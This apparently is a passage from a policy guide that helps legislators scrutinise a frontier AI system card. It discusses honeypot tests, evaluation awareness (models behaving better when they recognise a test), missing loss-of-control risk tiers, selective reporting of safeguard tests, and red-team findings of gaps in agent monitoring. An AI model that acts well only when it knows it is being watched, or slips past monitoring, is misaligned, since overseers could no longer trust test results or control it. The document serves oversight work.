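The rating is more troubling on the sixth question, because OpenAI released Astra even though the model reached the highest danger level. That level therefore does not by itself stop a release, and the decision must have rested on the safeguards. A legislator should spend most of the available time on the card's account of the safeguards, and ask OpenAI what test result would have led it to withhold the model.

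The second part is the alignment section, which covers whether the model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI revised this section on 9 September, six days after publication. According to the card's change log, OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training and how its "honeypot" test, which gives a model a tempting chance to misbehave, related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. These details matter for the third question because if a developer trains a model on situations much like the test, a good score may show only that the model learned those situations. A test built after training is better evidence, unless it closely resembles the training.

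OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". For example, a model that misbehaves in 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a failure (0.99 to the 300th power). So 300 clean tests are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but they can't rule out a rate of 0.5%, which would mean 5,000 failures a day if the model did a million tasks a day.

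Even this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. OpenAI tells readers to interpret the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model recognised 90% of the 300 tests and behaved well in all of those, only the other 30 would show how it normally acts. If it normally misbehaved 1% of the time, it would have a 74% chance of behaving well in all 300 tests. A nonexpert can do this calculation but needs a specialist to say how many tests the model recognised.

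OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the change log, because readers would have nothing to compare if a company edited its report quietly. Still, anyone who read the card in its first six days read a less cautious version. The log also lists changes to the name and substance of a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. If a behaviour's definition changes along with its name, a lower rate in the new report may not mean the behaviour has become rarer.

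The third part is a set of risk ratings that the card leaves out. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the policy document that SB 53 requires. The contents page lists risk tiers for four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI had promised to place each new model in one of three tiers in every category. The tiers don't appear in this card or in the cards for the two earlier releases since May. Four ratings are missing from each card, 12 in all, and someone with no knowledge of AI could find this by searching the three documents for the word "tier".

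The Midas Project says that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to serious risks. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the older ratings can't replace the missing ones. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, which would keep its promise to assess the models, but SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of the assessments made under the framework and their results. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, but a legislator can ask for the 12 ratings before any ruling.

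The omission may be less serious than it looks. The honeypot test and the findings on evaluation awareness both bear on loss of control, so OpenAI may have published much of the evidence without the conclusion. But the conclusion matters more to nonexperts, who can't interpret the test results and need the company to commit to a rating that others can dispute. Google DeepMind has at least published an argument that one of its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which let outside specialists find flaws in it.

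| Check | What a nonexpert can see | What needs independent verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is claimed | OpenAI rates Astra "critical" for cyberattacks and warns that clean alignment tests do not prove reliability. | Whether OpenAI's records support both statements |
| What was tested | OpenAI built some alignment tests after training. | The design of the tests, and attacks that nobody tried |
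| Whether the test supports the claim | Clean results say little about rare failures or new settings. | How often the model recognised a test and behaved better because of it |
| Whether the threshold came first | OpenAI published its risk tiers in May, four months before the card, but the card doesn't use them. | Whether staff already knew the results when they settled how to apply a threshold |
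| Who ran it | Whether the card names outside evaluators and says what each one did | Whether they had enough access and time, and whether OpenAI limited what they could publish |
| What would have stopped release | The highest cyber rating did not. | Whether the safeguards work, and whether anyone inside argued for a delay |
| What changed | OpenAI revised the alignment section after six days and listed the changes. | What prompted the revision |
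| What rivals state and this report omits | The card gives no rating for loss of control. Google DeepMind has published an argument about scheming. | Unreported results, including any private rating for loss of control |

The third column is long because it depends on access as much as on training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that outside testers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. The card tells readers to keep "monitoring limitations" in mind, but they can't judge from such a general warning how large the gaps are.

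Unreported results can be especially misleading. A safeguard that fails against 10% of attacks has a 12% chance of stopping every attack in a batch of 20. A company that ran ten such batches would have about a 73% chance of getting at least one perfect batch. If it reported only that batch, the report could be entirely true, but the reader would see only that the safeguard had stopped 20 attacks out of 20. A nonexpert can check for this by asking how many times the company ran the test in total. The company may give a false answer, but it would then risk breaking the ban on misleading statements, and an inspector with access could catch it.

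### How complete the reports are

One of SB 53's opening findings is that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) supports this. It found that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm, such as help with bioterrorism. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it has some reason to mark companies harshly, but readers can check whether a company published such tests.

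Wan, Klyman and colleagues score developers out of 100 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average fell to 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed some questions and added companies, so the fall doesn't prove that any given company disclosed less. Much of the index covers topics such as training data, so a company could score well and still write little about catastrophic risk.

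Neither comparison shows whether the published statements were true. The comparisons are most useful for the eighth question, because they help an overseer find a company that has disclosed what another says it can't. If one developer publishes the number of attacks that got past its safeguard, a rival that calls the figure too sensitive should explain why its case is different. The rival may have a good reason, such as a weakness in its safeguard that the number would reveal.

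The Midas Project's 2026 comparison needed no scoring system because it checked OpenAI's reports against OpenAI's own promises. This kind of check is probably the best first step for a nonexpert. Companies can reasonably disagree about what a good report contains, but a company has more trouble arguing that its own framework requires the wrong things. However, a developer that promises less will have fewer omissions in its reports, so an overseer should also compare developers' frameworks with one another.

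### Whether AI models can find the omissions

AI models are good at comparing long documents, so a legislator without staff might use one to make a comparison that would otherwise take days. Illinois seems to expect readers to use software, since the engrossed text of its act requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims".

But evidence from similar tasks is discouraging. Recchia's freelancers were no more accurate when they received AI-written lists of questions, and people who questioned a single AI adviser in the experiment by Carro and colleagues became more confident but not more accurate. An overseer who asks a chatbot "Is this report adequate?" would be relying on AI help in much the same way.

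A narrower task should be safer. The overseer gives the model the company's framework and latest report and asks it to list every promise in the framework. For each promise, the model must quote the passage in the report that fulfils it, or write "none". A person then looks up each quotation and searches the report for whatever the model says is missing.

Suppose a framework makes 100 promises and the report fulfils 90. The model finds nine of the ten omissions and wrongly marks five fulfilled promises as missing. Staff then search the report for 14 items, nine of which are real omissions. The model's d′ would be about 2.9, far higher than anyone achieved in the experiments on judging experts. These figures are invented, but a clerk could measure the real ones in an afternoon by deleting ten passages from an old report, asking the model what is missing, and counting the deletions it finds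 and the remaining passages it wrongly reports as missing.

The model an overseer uses may come from the company being questioned. OpenAI's model might assess a report against the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI treats that framework as the foundation of its approach, and so fail to flag the missing tiers. This could happen even if nobody rigged the model. Depending on the terms of the contract, the overseer's questions could also reach the company's servers before the hearing, so a committee that wants to surprise a witness should not use the company's model to draft them.

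A rival's model avoids some of these problems, but the rival gains if its competitor looks bad, and may share its competitor's wish for weak rules. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, is probably the best choice for sensitive work, because a legislature can run it on its own computers and keep confidential filings there. The strongest open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, but that lag should matter little for matching promises to passages. Running two models from different companies would also help if they don't make the same mistakes.

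Requiring quotations limits how far a biased model can mislead the reader, who can check whether each passage quoted from the report fulfils the promise it is cited for. The model's list of promises could still be incomplete, so someone should first go through the framework by hand and count them. For OpenAI's framework, reading the contents page would have been enough to add the four risk tiers to the list.

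A model comparing a company's documents cannot find a test result that the company left out of all of them. If a contractor got past a safeguard and the company never wrote about it, the comparison will not reveal the omission. It would then be a mistake to tell colleagues that an AI had checked the report and found nothing missing.
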